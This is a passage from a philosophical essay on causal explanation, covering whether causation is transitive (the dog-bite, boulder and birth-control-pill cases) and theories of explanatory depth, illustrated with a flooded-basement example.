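Taken literally, the condition also excludes many good explanations. If the owner thinks that Tuesday might have been a dry night, when a power cut would not flood the basement, she will rule that out once she hears of the flood. But if she suspects that power cuts flood basements only when something else goes wrong too, "the power failed" no longer counts as an explanation for her, although it is true and would satisfy most people. The definition also depends on a prior account of what it means for one event to have caused another. Dawid and Musio note that Halpern, who has worked on this problem for many years, admits that he has no fully satisfying account.

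Lewis also matched explanations to what the listener knows. Halpern and Pearl turn this into a definition that a program could check, but they leave out contrasts. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) adds them by replacing ordinary causes with causes of the difference between the outcome and a stated alternative.

*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) also considers the person giving the explanation. In its example, the listener, Bob, knows that E occurred, and that E occurs if A and B both do or if C does. Five combinations of A, B and C fit what he knows. If a speaker tells him that C did not occur, he can work out that A and B both did. If the speaker tells him that C did occur, he learns a cause of E, but four combinations are still possible. The first remark is more informative, but C's absence did not help to bring E about. We therefore can't judge how well a remark explains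 only by how much it teaches the listener, which is the difficulty that Railton left unsolved.

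## Whether the cause of a cause also causes the final effect

The storm caused the power cut, and the power cut caused the flood. It seems to follow that the storm caused the flood, and in the flood model the storm does make a flood more likely. An owner who keeps asking what caused the cause relies on this inference each time, but philosophers disagree about whether it is always valid. If it isn't, tracing an outcome back from cause to cause can lead to events that did not cause it.

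The disagreement is about whether causation is transitive. "Taller than" is transitive, because if Ann is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Cal, Ann must be taller than Cal. "Touching" is not transitive, because the first book on a shelf touches the second and the second touches the third, but the first does not touch the third. Broadbent sets out three possible answers: a cause of a cause is always, only sometimes, or never a cause of the final effect. He knows of nobody who finds "never" plausible, and a snooker shot is a counterexample to it. Striking the white ball makes it hit the red, which makes the red roll into the pocket, and striking the white is also a cause of the red's going in. Lewis answered "always", and the philosopher Ned Hall has also defended transitivity. Hitchcock and Broadbent answer "sometimes".

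### The case for "always"

Lewis had a technical reason for his answer. He wanted to say that one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first, but this test misses causes that have a backup. *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs* (Hitchcock, 2001) discusses a version of the problem in which a trainee assassin shoots and kills a victim while a supervisor stands ready to fire if the trainee loses his nerve. The trainee's shot caused the death, but the victim would have died without it. Lewis therefore looked for a chain of dependences between the shot and the death. Without the shot, no bullet would have been in flight. Without the bullet in flight, the victim would have lived, because by then the trainee had fired and the supervisor had not. If such a chain is enough for causation, the shot caused the death, and causation is transitive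 by definition.

A second reason is that Lewis wanted a notion of cause that does not favour conspicuous causes over dull ones, so he was willing to count the birth of a driver's grandmother among the causes of a crash. Hall similarly holds that events far back in an effect's history are among its causes, though they are usually not worth mentioning. Broadbent replies that someone can be even-handed without accepting transitivity, by holding that the causes of an event are all the events without which it would not have happened, however remote or boring. That relation treats every event alike but is not transitive.

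Broadbent thinks the best argument that the cause of a cause always causes the final effect is that causal links seem to combine. Someone who throws a rock at a bottle breaks it by making the rock hit it. If the rock misses, or a meteorite smashes the bottle just before the rock arrives, the throw did not break the bottle. The throw causes the breakage through the links in between, as it would if causation were transitive. Touching does not work this way, since whether one book touches another does not depend on whether both touch a third. Anyone who thinks causation is only sometimes transitive needs another explanation of why the links combine when they do.

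### Long chains and weak causes

People are often reluctant to say that a remote event caused an outcome, but this need not be because transitivity has failed. The storm's effect on the flood, 0.315, is its effect on the power supply, 0.45, multiplied by the power supply's effect on the basement, 0.7. The reason is that a storm turns 45 nights in every 100 from nights with power into nights without, and each of those nights becomes 0.7 more likely to end in a flood. In symbols:

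Pr(Y | S) − Pr(Y | not S) = [Pr(P | S) − Pr(P | not S)] × [Pr(Y | P) − Pr(Y | not P)]

The formula holds whenever P is a yes-or-no variable that screens off S from Y. If both brackets on the right are positive, their product is too, so a cause of a cause must make the final effect more likely. Eells and Sober (1983) proved in *Probabilistic Causality and the Question of Transitivity* that screening off is sufficient for transitivity in this sense.

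Dilution can make the product very small but never zero. Ten links with an effect of 0.5 each give a total effect of about 0.001. By Woodward's test, the first event is still a cause, but removing it would prevent only about one outcome in a thousand.

A cause's effect does not weaken along a chain if every link is certain. Broadbent cites the old rhyme in which a missing nail leads to the loss of a shoe, then a horse, a rider, a battle and a kingdom. If each of the five links is certain, the missing nail has an effect of 1 on the loss of the kingdom. If each link has an effect of 0.9, the total effect is 0.59, and if each has an effect of 0.5, it is 0.03.

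The same multiplication works for a single night. The probability that the storm was necessary for Tuesday's flood is 0.9 × 0.875 = 0.7875, the product of the probabilities for the two links. In a chain like this one, if each event was necessary for the next on a particular occasion, the first was necessary for the last, however many links there were and however unlikely the sequence looked beforehand.

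Broadbent offers a related explanation of why he is unwilling to call his own birth a cause of his writing the paper. When a causal chain is long and mostly unknown, we suspect that one of its events would have happened anyway. He went to school in one town, but he might have written the same paper had he gone to school in another. A link with a reliable backup has an effect near zero, and one such link brings the product of the effects along the chain near zero.

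### A change that makes no difference

The philosopher Michael McDermott published a harder case in 1995. A right-handed terrorist plans to set off a bomb by pressing a button. Before he can, a dog bites his right hand, so he presses the button with his left, and the bomb explodes. The bite caused him to press the button with his left hand, and doing so caused the explosion. Yet hardly anyone would say that the bite caused the explosion.

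The chain is short and each link is certain, so dilution is not the problem. Hitchcock represents the case with three variables. D is 1 if the dog bites and 0 if it doesn't. P is 0 if nobody presses the button, 1 if the terrorist presses it with his right hand and 2 if he uses his left. E is 1 if the bomb explodes and 0 if it doesn't.

- P := 1 + D
- E := 1 if P is 1 or 2, otherwise 0

Changing D changes P from 2 to 1, and changing P from 2 to 0 changes E. But no value of D makes P equal to 0, so the bite's effect on P makes no difference to the explosion. Hitchcock calls this a failure of composition. In terms of contrasts, the bite explains why the terrorist used his left hand rather than his right, while the explosion depends on his pressing the button rather than leaving it alone.

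One way to save transitivity is to deny that a causal chain links the bite to the explosion. L. A. Paul proposed that causes and effects are aspects of events. On this view, the bite caused the pressing to be left-handed, but the bomb went off because the button was pressed, whichever hand pressed it. Hall objected that the same puzzle arises if the bitten man instead orders an underling to press the button. The bite causes the order and the order causes the explosion, but the order is not an aspect of the button-pressing the man would otherwise have done.

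Lewis was willing to accept that the bite caused the explosion. His theory already allowed for causes without which the effect would still have happened, such as the trainee's shot, so he saw no reason to exclude the bite. Broadbent answers that we accept the trainee's shot as a cause because it so clearly was one, and that we judge just as firmly that the bite was not.

Hitchcock also supposes that the dog could have mauled the man so badly that he could not press anything. In that case, the bomb exploded because the dog bit his hand rather than mauling him, and the bite does count as a cause. Hitchcock thinks this is the right verdict for anyone who takes the mauling seriously as an alternative. Whether the bite caused the explosion therefore depends partly on which alternatives the speaker has in mind.

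### A threat and the escape from it

Hitchcock takes his other main example from an early draft of Hall's *Two Concepts of Causation*. A boulder rolls down a mountain towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The boulder caused him to duck, and ducking caused him to survive, but the boulder, which created the danger he escaped, did not cause him to survive.

This is not because the boulder is too remote or too dull to mention, as Lewis might say of the grandmother. Broadbent points out that the first event in cases like this is usually conspicuous, because it threatens the outcome. Such cases are also common. Suppose a power cut causes the house next door to run its pump on a battery, and the battery keeps the basement dry. Nobody would say that the power cut kept the basement dry.

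Examples like these led Hitchcock to replace Lewis's chains with a test of one route at a time. A route from a cause to an effect is active if changing the cause would still change the effect when every variable on any other route is held at its actual value. An event is a cause if at least one active route runs from it to the effect. In the assassination, one route runs directly from the trainee's shot to the death and another runs through the supervisor, who did not shoot. If we hold the supervisor's inaction fixed and suppose that the trainee did not shoot either, the victim lives. The direct route is therefore active, and the trainee's shot caused the death. Hitchcock reaches the same verdict as Lewis without assuming transitivity.

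The dog-bite case has only one route, and it is inactive. The boulder has two routes to the hiker's survival, the direct threat and the ducking. To isolate the route through the ducking, we would need to hold something on the direct route fixed, but the model has no variable there. We can only remove the boulder, and then the hiker is safe whether or not he ducks. So neither route is active, and the boulder did not cause him to survive.

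Hitchcock admits that adding one more variable reverses this verdict. Let B be 1 if the boulder is a metre from the hiker's head, too close for him to start ducking. If B is held at 1 and the boulder never fell, the hiker sees nothing coming, does not duck and dies. The route through the ducking is now active, and the boulder seems to have saved his life. Hitchcock replies that this is a poor model, because it requires us to take seriously a boulder that arrives in front of someone's head without having fallen. If the hiker had stood in front of a hidden machine that launched a second boulder whenever the first one fell, we would take the possibility seriously, and the first boulder would have saved him by making him duck in time.

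That reply gives sensible answers, but a modeller must judge which possibilities are too far-fetched before the test settles anything. In *How to Trace a Causal Process*, Gallow aims for a more stable theory, in which adding variables to a model never requires withdrawing a claim about what caused what.

### Double prevention and the power cut

Broadbent calls both the dog bite and the boulder cases of "double prevention", but philosophers usually use the term more narrowly. According to Skow's *Two Concepts of Double Prevention* (2023), double prevention happens when A prevents B from preventing C. The power cut is an example, since it stops the pump from keeping the water out.

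In this narrower sense, double prevention is a problem for Hall's version of "always". The flood depended on the power cut, but no physical process connects the two. Hall thinks that in cases like this, the idea that an event is a cause if an effect depends on it conflicts with the ideas that causation is transitive and that processes connect causes to their effects. He concludes that production, which is transitive, and dependence, which is not, are two kinds of causation, and that Lewis's kind of theory can describe only one of them.

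On Hall's view, the power cut causes the flood only in the sense of dependence, so the owner can't use the transitivity of production to conclude that the storm caused the flood, but she can instead test the storm's effect on the flood directly. Skow, by contrast, argues that double prevention fails to be causation only where A stops B before B has begun to prevent anything. If the pump was already keeping the water out when the power failed, his argument gives no reason to deny that the power cut caused the flood.

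In each of these cases, the nearer cause still causes the final effect. The hiker survived because he ducked, even though the boulder that made him duck did not cause his survival. A full account would also include the boulder. In Skow's terms, its fall is a reason why his ducking was a reason he survived, since ducking saved him only because the boulder was coming.

### Two routes that cancel

The philosopher Germund Hesslow described a different kind of failure in 1976. Birth control pills put a chemical into the blood that raises the risk of thrombosis, a dangerous blood clot. But they also lower that risk by preventing pregnancy, which itself raises the risk of thrombosis.

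Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of a group of women would become pregnant without the pill and none would with it. The pill then changes the pregnancy rate by −0.5. Let pregnancy add 1 point to a woman's score on some scale of risk, and let the chemical add 0.5. The total effect of the pill is

(−0.5 × 1) + 0.5 = 0

The pill has a total effect on pregnancy, and pregnancy has a total effect on thrombosis, but the pill has no total effect on thrombosis. If the chemical added only 0.3 points, the pill's total effect on thrombosis would be −0.2 points, and transitivity would hold in the sense that the pill made some difference.

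The pill changes the risk of every woman in the group, but the changes average to zero. It adds 0.5 points of risk for women who would not have become pregnant without it. For women who would have, it removes 1 point and adds 0.5, a net reduction of 0.5 points.

The pill's routes to thrombosis can also be separated, which would not make sense for the boulder's. Researchers could hold pregnancy fixed by studying women who cannot conceive, and could in principle hold the chemical fixed by comparing the pill with a contraceptive that does not produce it. They could then measure the effect of each route, which makes the pill a contributing cause of thrombosis in Woodward's sense. Hitchcock allows for both answers, suggesting that we sometimes want to know about a single route and sometimes about the net effect of all the routes.

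Philosophers once argued at length about whether the pill is a positive or a negative cause. Weinberger's *The Red Herring of Probability Raising* traces the dispute to theories that required a cause to raise the probability of its effect. Some required it to do so whatever the background conditions, and Ellery Eells dismissed the average effect as "a sorry excuse for a causal concept". Weinberger thinks causal graphs have removed the need to choose one answer. An arrow in a graph means that one variable influences another. Once researchers have dealt with confounding, they can use the data to find out whether the influence is positive, negative or mixed in a given population.

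### When the links add up

In his own answer to the puzzle about adding up, Broadbent asks whether the cause is a difference between the situation in which the effect happened and one in which it did not. The usual question is whether the effect would have happened without the cause. Oxygen does not help explain why someone arrived late rather than on time, because she would have been breathing in either case. Her oversleeping is a difference between the two cases, so it can explain the lateness. Broadbent therefore requires of every cause that it would not have occurred if the effect had not occurred.

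The boulder fails the condition. If the hiker had died, that would have been because he did not duck, not because no boulder fell. The ducking passes. Broadbent then shows when a chain of events c, d and e guarantees that the first event passes. It does so if these three claims are true together:

1. If d had not occurred, e would not have occurred.
2. If e had not occurred, d would not have occurred.
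3. If d had not occurred, c would not have occurred.

It follows that if e had not occurred, c would not have occurred. In the dog-bite case, the three claims cannot all be true. If d is the pressing of the button, the third claim is false, because the dog might have bitten the man anyway. If d is specifically a left-handed pressing, the third claim may be true, but the first is false, because the man would have used his right hand if it had been uninjured.

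Lewis would have rejected the second and third claims because they reason backwards from effects to causes. Broadbent answers that people do reason this way. According to the philosopher Daniel Hausman, engineers who want to know what a burst pipe would do to a nuclear plant consider what might burst it, such as an earthquake or an attack, rather than imagining that it bursts by miracle. Even so, Broadbent's condition leaves it unclear whether the storm was a cause, although the storm more than tripled the chance of a flood. The answer depends on whether there would have been no storm if the basement had stayed dry on Tuesday. In the flood model about 86% of dry nights are calm, but the basement might also have stayed dry because the storm missed the power line.

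Halpern, in *Sufficient Conditions for Causality to be Transitive*, reaches a clearer result without reasoning backwards. He considers only but-for causes, those without which the effect would not have occurred. Suppose that X is a but-for cause of M, and M is a but-for cause of Y. Then X is a but-for cause of Y if two conditions hold:

- For every value that M can take, some value of X would produce it.
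- Every route from X to Y passes through M.

The proof, in outline, is that since M is a but-for cause of Y, some other value of M would have changed Y. By the first condition, some change to X would have given M that value. By the second, X can affect Y only through M, so that change to X would also have changed Y.

If M is a yes-or-no variable, the first condition holds automatically, because X has already been shown to change M. The dog bite example violates the first condition because the dog cannot stop the terrorist from pressing the button. The boulder and pill examples violate the second, as does another of Halpern's examples, in which a doctor treats a patient on Monday, so a second doctor does not treat him on Tuesday. Two doses would have killed him, so the lack of a second dose keeps him alive. Monday's treatment does not keep him alive, because without it he would have received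 a single harmless dose on Tuesday.

| Chain | Does the first event change the last overall? | Does it influence the last along the chain? | What decides the matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm, power cut, flood | Yes | Yes | A yes-or-no link and no side route |
| Dog bite, left-handed press, explosion | No | No | The bite cannot stop the button from being pressed |
| Boulder, ducking, survival | No | Only in a model that separates the threat from the ducking | The boulder also creates the danger |
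| Pill, pregnancy, thrombosis | Not on average | Yes | The chemical offsets the effect of preventing pregnancy |

Halpern's conditions are enough for transitivity but not always necessary. Transitivity can also hold when there is a second route that does not cancel the first, as when a storm floods a basement both by cutting the power and by bringing rain. His result also does not cover backups like the supervisor, because the trainee's shot is not a but-for cause of the death. But for ordinary chains it supplies the explanation that Broadbent wanted. The first event causes the last when it affects the last only through the middle event and can make the changes that matter, even if causation is not transitive in general.

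### What people infer

Halpern suspects that people think of causation as transitive because the causal chains they meet in daily life usually are. He bases this mainly on introspection and asking colleagues, who found counterexamples hard to invent. Samuel Johnson and Woo-kyoung Ahn tested people's judgements directly in five experiments, reported in *Causal networks or causal islands?* (2015).

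For chains of events running from A to B to C, participants rated how strongly A caused B, B caused C and A caused C. In one chain, Carl studied, learned the material and got a perfect score on a test. In another, Brad drank a glass of wine, fell asleep and dreamed. Participants rated both links in each chain as strongly causal. They agreed that studying caused Carl's perfect score but denied that the wine caused Brad's dream.

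Johnson and Ahn (2017), in *Causal Mechanisms*, explain the difference by how people store what they know. Studying, learning and doing well form a single familiar pattern, but wine causing sleep and sleep causing dreams are two separate patterns. Johnson and Ahn suggest that most people similarly know that sex causes pregnancy and that pregnancy causes nausea, but have no stored connection between sex and nausea. When asked whether A caused C, people look for a story that leads from A to C, and say no if they can't find one.

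The obvious alternative is that participants correctly noticed that causation was not transitive in some chains, and the last two experiments tested explanations of this kind. The rejected chains did not have weaker links than the accepted ones, so dilution was not the reason. The middle event also screened off the first from the last, which it would not have done if the wine affected dreams by another route. When other researchers taught people about unfamiliar events, so that nobody could rely on a stored pattern, people did combine the links and infer that A affected C.

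These results are good evidence about when people are willing to use the word "cause", but they do not count against transitivity itself. If wine makes sleep more likely, sleep makes dreaming more likely, and sleep is the only route, then by Eells and Sober's proof wine makes dreaming more likely, so someone who wanted Brad to dream less would have a reason to keep him from drinking it. Participants who denied that the wine caused the dream may have meant that it was the wrong sort of thing to mention, or they may never have connected the two links.

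## Whether explanations at lower levels are deeper

Someone who doesn't see why wine causes dreams may ask for the mechanism, and an account of what alcohol does to the sleeping brain will seem deeper than the bare causal claim. Similarly, "the basement flooded because the power failed" seems shallower than a description of the pump, which in turn seems shallower than one of currents and magnetic fields. If depth depends only on level, each explanation is worse than the one at the level below. If matter also has no lowest level, there is always a better explanation than any we have.

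### Depth as range of invariance

Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, define depth without mentioning levels. They write a causal explanation as a short argument:

- X₁ = x₁, …, Xₙ = xₙ
- Y = g(X₁, …, Xₙ)
- Therefore Y = y = g(x₁, …, xₙ)

The first line gives the actual values of the causes, the second a generalisation relating causes to outcome, and the third the outcome. The form resembles Hempel's, but the generalisation need not be a law and may fail for other systems. It must be at least roughly true of the system in question, and it must still hold under at least one "testing" intervention, meaning a change to the causes that should change the outcome if the generalisation is right.

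Hitchcock and Woodward's main example is the equation for a plant's height, Y = a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + U, where X₁ is the amount of water, X₂ the amount of fertiliser and U whatever the equation leaves out. Suppose that each litre of water adds 2 centimetres, each gram of fertiliser adds 0.5, and U is 5. A plant that gets 10 litres and 20 grams grows to 35 centimetres. With 12 litres it would have reached 39, and if the equation is right about that, it helps to explain the plant's height. With 200 litres the equation gives more than four metres, but the roots would have rotted. A theory of the plant's physiology would cover the overwatered plant as well as the healthy one, so it holds under a wider range of interventions. Hitchcock and Woodward therefore count its explanations as deeper.

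The simple equation still explains, though less deeply. A theory that required laws would have trouble allowing for this difference in depth, because a generalisation is either a law or it is not. Invariance comes in degrees, and Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, gives this as a reason for preferring it to lawhood. Most generalisations in biology and the social sciences have exceptions, so if only laws could explain, those sciences would explain almost nothing.

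Older theories also valued generality, but they measured it by how many other things a law covers. Galileo's law explains why an object took three seconds to fall by the height of the drop. Joining it to a law about gases with the word "and" produces a statement that covers many more things but explains the fall no better. Or suppose that one nerve circuit occurs in both snails and humans and another in a single species of snail. Generalisations about the two circuits explain equally well if they hold under the same interventions, however many animals have each circuit. Hitchcock and Woodward's reason is that an explanation shows what an outcome depends on, which requires facts about how the same system would behave under other conditions rather than facts about other systems.

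This also gives Hitchcock and Woodward an answer to Philip Kitcher, who held that good explanations unify by deriving many facts from a few patterns of argument. Kitcher argued that taking birth control pills does not explain why a man fails to become pregnant, because that explanation belongs to a less unified set than one that cites his sex. But Galileo's law is less unified than Newton's laws, so by the same reasoning it would not explain anything either. Hitchcock and Woodward can reject the birth control explanation and still accept Galileo's law, because they require an explanatory generalization to hold under at least one testing intervention and allow degrees of depth above that threshold.

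They list seven ways in which one generalisation may be more invariant than another. Several of them overlap, and the main ones are these:

- It gives more accurate values over the same range, as when someone measures the acceleration of falling objects more precisely.
- It holds over a wider range. Newton's laws of motion work well at low speeds, and special relativity corrects them at high ones.
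- Its range has no gaps near the actual value. Someone could add a term to Galileo's law that happens to be zero for drops of exactly 10 and 20 metres. The new formula would be right at those heights and wrong in between, like a stopped clock that is right twice a day, and Hitchcock and Woodward deny that it explains anything.
- It depends less on how someone makes the change. Pouring a whole season's water on the plant on the last day will not make it tall, so an equation with a variable for each week's water is better than one with only the total.
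- It includes as a variable something that the other generalisation leaves in the background.

Hitchcock and Woodward think the last of these may be the most fundamental, and Newton's improvement on Galileo is their example. Galileo's law for objects near the ground is h = 4.9t², with the height h in metres and the time t in seconds, so an object that falls 44.1 metres takes 3 seconds. Newton's laws give

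h = (GM / 2R²) × t²

where M and R are the planet's mass and radius and G is a constant. For the earth, the part in brackets comes to 4.9, and the two laws agree. But if the earth had twice its mass and the same radius, the fall would take about 2.1 seconds, and on Mars it would take about 4.9. Newton's laws give these answers and Galileo's does not. They also explain Galileo's law itself by showing what the figure of 4.9 depends on. The combined law about falling objects and gases also implies Galileo's law, but it does not show any change that would have made Galileo's law false.

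### When a lower level is deeper

Newton's explanation adds a planet, which is much larger than the falling object, so its greater depth does not come from describing smaller things. An explanation can also become deeper without changing level. Suppose that groundwater enters a basement at 300 litres an hour and the floor covers 50 square metres. Once the pump has stopped, the water rises 6 millimetres an hour, so a five-hour power cut leaves it 30 millimetres deep. This rule explains the depth better than "the power failed" does, because we can use it to work out how deep the water would have been after a shorter or longer power cut. It does so without mentioning any part of the pump. Hitchcock and Woodward make the same complaint about Lewis's early theory of causation. Saying that the charge on a wire caused the electric field around it answers only one question about what would have happened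 otherwise, while Coulomb's law can be used to answer many.

Looking inside the pump helps when it reveals something else that the flood depends on. An account that includes a battery as a variable gives the right answer whether or not the owner connects one. But redescribing the impeller's turning as the motion of many atoms adds no depth if it doesn't reveal anything else that would have stopped the flood.

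Explanations can differ in depth in this sense even if there is no lowest level. A physicist can rank Newton's laws as deeper than Galileo's by comparing what each gets right about falling objects, and can rank general relativity as deeper than both without knowing whether a final theory exists. If there is no final theory, no explanation is the deepest, but we can still compare two explanations, just as we can compare two whole numbers although no whole number is the largest.

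The theory still tends to favour the lower level. Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, points out that a complete account of a mechanism's parts answers every question that a summary of its behaviour answers, and also says what would happen if the summary broke down. Weslake (2010), in *Explanatory Depth*, concludes more generally that if the laws of fundamental physics hold under every physically possible change, explanations that use them are always deepest on this measure, and no biologist or economist could give a deeper one. Interventionism can therefore allow an endless sequence of levels and still rank the lower ones as deeper.

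### What counts as a wider range

Critics have asked what "a wider range of interventions" means. The conference abstract *Invariance and Explanatory Depth* considers the simplest answer, which is to count the interventions. A driver can put a car into third gear by infinitely many slightly different hand movements, so any generalisation that survives one intervention survives infinitely many, and all such generalisations would rank equally. This is a problem for counting, but ranges can still be compared by inclusion. For example, there are infinitely many temperatures between 0 and 10 degrees and between 0 and 20, but the second range contains the first. Woodward compares ranges this way and accepts that two generalisations whose ranges only partly overlap may have no ranking.

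Marcellesi (2016), in *Causation and Experimentation from Philosophy to Evidence-Based Policy*, objects that depth in this sense is only predictive power. Suppose two formulas fit the same 50 observations and correctly predict what would happen if someone set the cause to a 51st value, but only the first is right about a 52nd. Hitchcock and Woodward count the first as deeper, though it differs only in making one more correct prediction. Marcellesi infers that depth cannot help scientists who use "inference to the best explanation", which means choosing between theories that fit the evidence equally well by asking which explains it better. They would have to know which formula makes the true predictions before they could know which is deeper.

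That seems right about inference to the best explanation, but it is a weaker objection to the theory of depth. The predictions here are about interventions, and although a barometer can forecast storms reliably, it gives false predictions about what would happen if we intervened on it. Interventionists hold that to explain something is to supply this kind of information, so they would expect a better explanation to supply more of it. The objection will persuade only someone who already thinks that explaining involves more than this.

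Imbert (2013) gives a more specific counterexample in *Relevance, Not Invariance, Explanatoriness, Not Manipulability*. Kepler discovered that a line from the sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, and physicists can explain this in two ways. The first uses a general theorem about angular momentum, L, a measure of how much a body is circling a given point. The line sweeps out area at the rate L / 2m, where m is the planet's mass, and L changes only if a force exerts a torque, or twisting effect, about the sun. The sun's pull points straight at the sun, so it exerts no torque and the rate is constant.

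The second explanation, Newton's own, uses triangles. Newton divides the orbit into short steps of equal time. In one step the planet moves from A to B. With no force acting, it would travel the same distance again in a straight line, to c, and the triangles SAB and SBc, where S is the sun, would have equal areas. The sun's pull at B moves the end of the second step from c to a point C, parallel to SB. The triangles SBc and SBC have the same base, SB, and the same height, so their areas are equal too. This holds however strong the pull is, provided it points towards the sun.

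The theorem can be used to work out how the areas would change if another planet pulled sideways, and Newton's triangles can't. But the triangles show that the areas would still be equal under a different law for the strength of forces, which the theorem doesn't show. Since neither explanation covers every change the other does, Hitchcock and Woodward's theory doesn't rank them. Imbert thinks Newton's explanation is plainly better, because it leaves out the strength of the pull, which makes no difference to whether the areas are equal. He proposes an opposite measure, by which an explanation is deeper if it shows that the outcome would have been the same in more circumstances.

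Imbert accepts that the general theorem is more useful to someone who wants to control things, and the two measures seem to suit different questions. The direction of the force is enough to explain whether the areas are equal, which is a yes-or-no outcome. Explaining a quantity, such as how fast the rate of sweeping changes, also requires the strength of any sideways force.

### Deeper by leaving things out

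Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2018), in *Stability, Breadth and Guidance*, find a similar division within interventionism. In his later work, Woodward counts it as a virtue when a generalisation holds across many background circumstances, which he calls stability. Blanchard and colleagues argue that there are two ways to make a generalisation more stable. One is to state a condition that used to be in the background. "High cholesterol causes heart disease" improves when it specifies low-density cholesterol, since the high-density kind is largely harmless. The revised claim covers the same cases of heart disease but gives more information about when to expect them, which they call guidance. The other way is to find a claim that holds in more circumstances, which they call breadth. Pregnancy can cause a blockage in the lungs by causing a blood clot, but smoking can cause such clots too.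 "Clots cause blockages" therefore holds wherever "pregnancy causes blockages" does, and in other cases.

On their reading, Hitchcock and Woodward's theory counts only guidance toward depth. In the basement example, mentioning the battery adds guidance. Citing the pump's stopping instead of the power cut adds breadth, because a seized bearing would also stop the pump. Adding breadth this way doesn't require a smaller scale or more variables.

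Weslake wants a measure of depth on which higher-level explanations can be deeper than lower-level ones. He takes an example from Woodward, in which a piston moves back and a gas expands at constant temperature. One explanation of the new pressure follows each of the 10²³ or so molecules through its collisions. The other uses the gas law, which implies that doubling the volume halves the pressure. Woodward had suggested that the first explanation leaves out the conditions under which the pressure would have been different. Weslake disagrees, because someone who knew the laws of molecular motion could also apply them to other starting points, which is how physicists show that nearly all starting points lead to the same pressure.

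Weslake proposes that an explanation can also be deeper because it is more abstract, meaning that the whole explanation applies to a wider range of possible systems. Although the molecular laws are extremely general, an explanation that combines them with the exact position of every molecule applies only to a gas in that exact state. The gas-law explanation applies to any gas with the same temperature and volume, and would still apply if molecules obeyed Newton's mechanics instead of quantum mechanics.

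This accounts for some explanations that seem good because they omit causes. The biologist Ronald Fisher explained why many species have about as many males as females. Suppose a population has 100 males and 50 females, and each female has four offspring. Each of the 200 offspring has one father, so males have two offspring on average. Parents who produce daughters then have more grandchildren, and daughters become more common until the numbers are even. The argument works from nearly any starting ratio. A full history of births in one population would describe how that population reached equality, but it would not show that the population would have reached equality even if the births had gone differently.

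Weslake admits that nobody can measure abstraction, because most explanations apply to infinitely many possible systems. He can only rank one explanation above another when it applies to every system the other does and more. He is also comparing ideal explanations. An actual explanation of a trait by genes leaves out the molecules as well as the animal's visible features, so it need not be less abstract than an explanation by those features. His argument establishes that invariance and abstraction can conflict, but not how much of one is worth giving up for the other.

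*Depth* (Strevens 2011), a summary of Michael Strevens's book of that name, makes the removal of detail part of the definition of a good explanation. In his "kairetic" theory, the explainer starts with a true causal story that implies the event, in principle one that goes down to the physical level. The explainer then makes the story as abstract as possible while it still implies that the event happens, or makes it highly probable. The details that remain made a difference to whether the event happened, and the rest only influenced how it happened.

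An account of the flooded basement might include the oak that fell, the moment the lights went out, the 300 litres of water an hour and the motion of every molecule in the pump. The tree's species can be left out, because the basement would still have flooded if the oak had been a beech. The exact flow can become "more water than the pit can hold". The resulting explanation is roughly that the pump had no power while a lot of groundwater was coming in. This is a high-level explanation, although the procedure may have started from a low-level one. Strevens therefore distinguishes two senses of depth, closeness to the physical level and striking generality, and his theory allows for both.

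Strevens's account also explains why scientists put falsehoods into their models. The standard explanation of Boyle's law, which relates a gas's pressure and volume, treats the molecules as infinitely small so that they never collide. Real molecules collide constantly. Strevens thinks the collisions make no difference to whether the law holds, and that pretending they don't happen is a way of communicating this.

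Unlimited abstraction would make explanations vague, so Strevens requires a balance of generality, accuracy and cohesion. An explanation is cohesive if the processes it describes are closely similar. "The power failed or the water main burst" is more general than "the power failed", but it isn't cohesive because it joins two quite different processes. The reviewers of *Depth* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* object that the book offers no way to measure these three qualities or weigh them against each other. They add that Woodward's account of explanation may even be better than Strevens's by his own criteria, if it is more general and only slightly less accurate. Without weights, Strevens's theory works best where removing a detail doesn't reduce accuracy or cohesion, as with the species of the tree.

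### Proportionality

The best-known example in this debate is Stephen Yablo's pigeon, which has learned to peck at red things and nothing else. It pecks when shown a scarlet card. Scarlet is a shade of red, so "because it was scarlet" and "because it was red" both seem to explain the pecking. But the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson card, so "because it was red" is the better explanation. Yablo called a cause proportional when it contains enough detail for its effect and no more. By this standard, "because it was scarlet" is too specific and "because it was coloured" is too general.

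Marcellesi uses a similar case against Hitchcock and Woodward. Some water in a room at −19.6°C is frozen. This can be explained by a generalisation on which the water is frozen if and only if the room is at or below freezing point, or by one that uses the room's exact temperature as its variable. Both give the same answers about what would happen at other temperatures, so they are equally deep on Hitchcock and Woodward's theory, yet proportionality favours the first. Marcellesi treats this as a reason to reject the theory. But Woodward doesn't claim that range of invariance is the only thing that makes an explanation good, and he has adopted proportionality as a further requirement. He holds that an explanation should convey the conditions under which the effect would have been different, without listing changes to the cause that leave the effect the same.

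Franklin-Hall argues that Woodward's proportionality requirement gives no reason to prefer the higher level. Suppose the cause variable has just two values, scarlet and cyan. If the card had been cyan, the pigeon would not have pecked, so each value of the cause goes with one value of the effect, as Woodward requires. A variable with the values red and not red meets the requirement no better. The same method works for any event. For example, an explanation of the flood can cite the voltage at the pump being 0.00 rather than 230.00, and this very exact cause also meets the requirement.

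An obvious objection is that scarlet and cyan leave out all the other colours. If the values of the cause had to cover every possibility, red and not red would be a better choice. But the pigeon would also peck if someone offered it food, tickled its chin or stimulated the right part of its brain, so the variable that covers the most possibilities would be better still. Its first value is "red card or food or tickling or electrical stimulation". Similarly, ecologists who explain a shortage of rabbits by a rise in the number of foxes would instead have to cite "foxes or flood or hunters or rabbit influenza or an earthquake".

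Franklin-Hall then tries adding Woodward's requirement of stability. The long list is unstable, since red cards work only in the light and food may work only if its smell reaches the pigeon. But someone can write these conditions into the list, giving "a red card in good light, or food upwind, or …", until no change in the background could upset it. This explanation is proportional, complete and perfectly stable, but we learn little more from it than that something happened that was enough to make the pigeon peck. Franklin-Hall concludes that interventionists need an independent rule about which variables are acceptable. The rule might be metaphysical, such as a requirement that variables pick out natural properties, or practical, such as John Campbell's proposal to prefer variables that people can manipulate. For example, we can easily change what someone does by talking to them, but not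 by adjusting their neurons.

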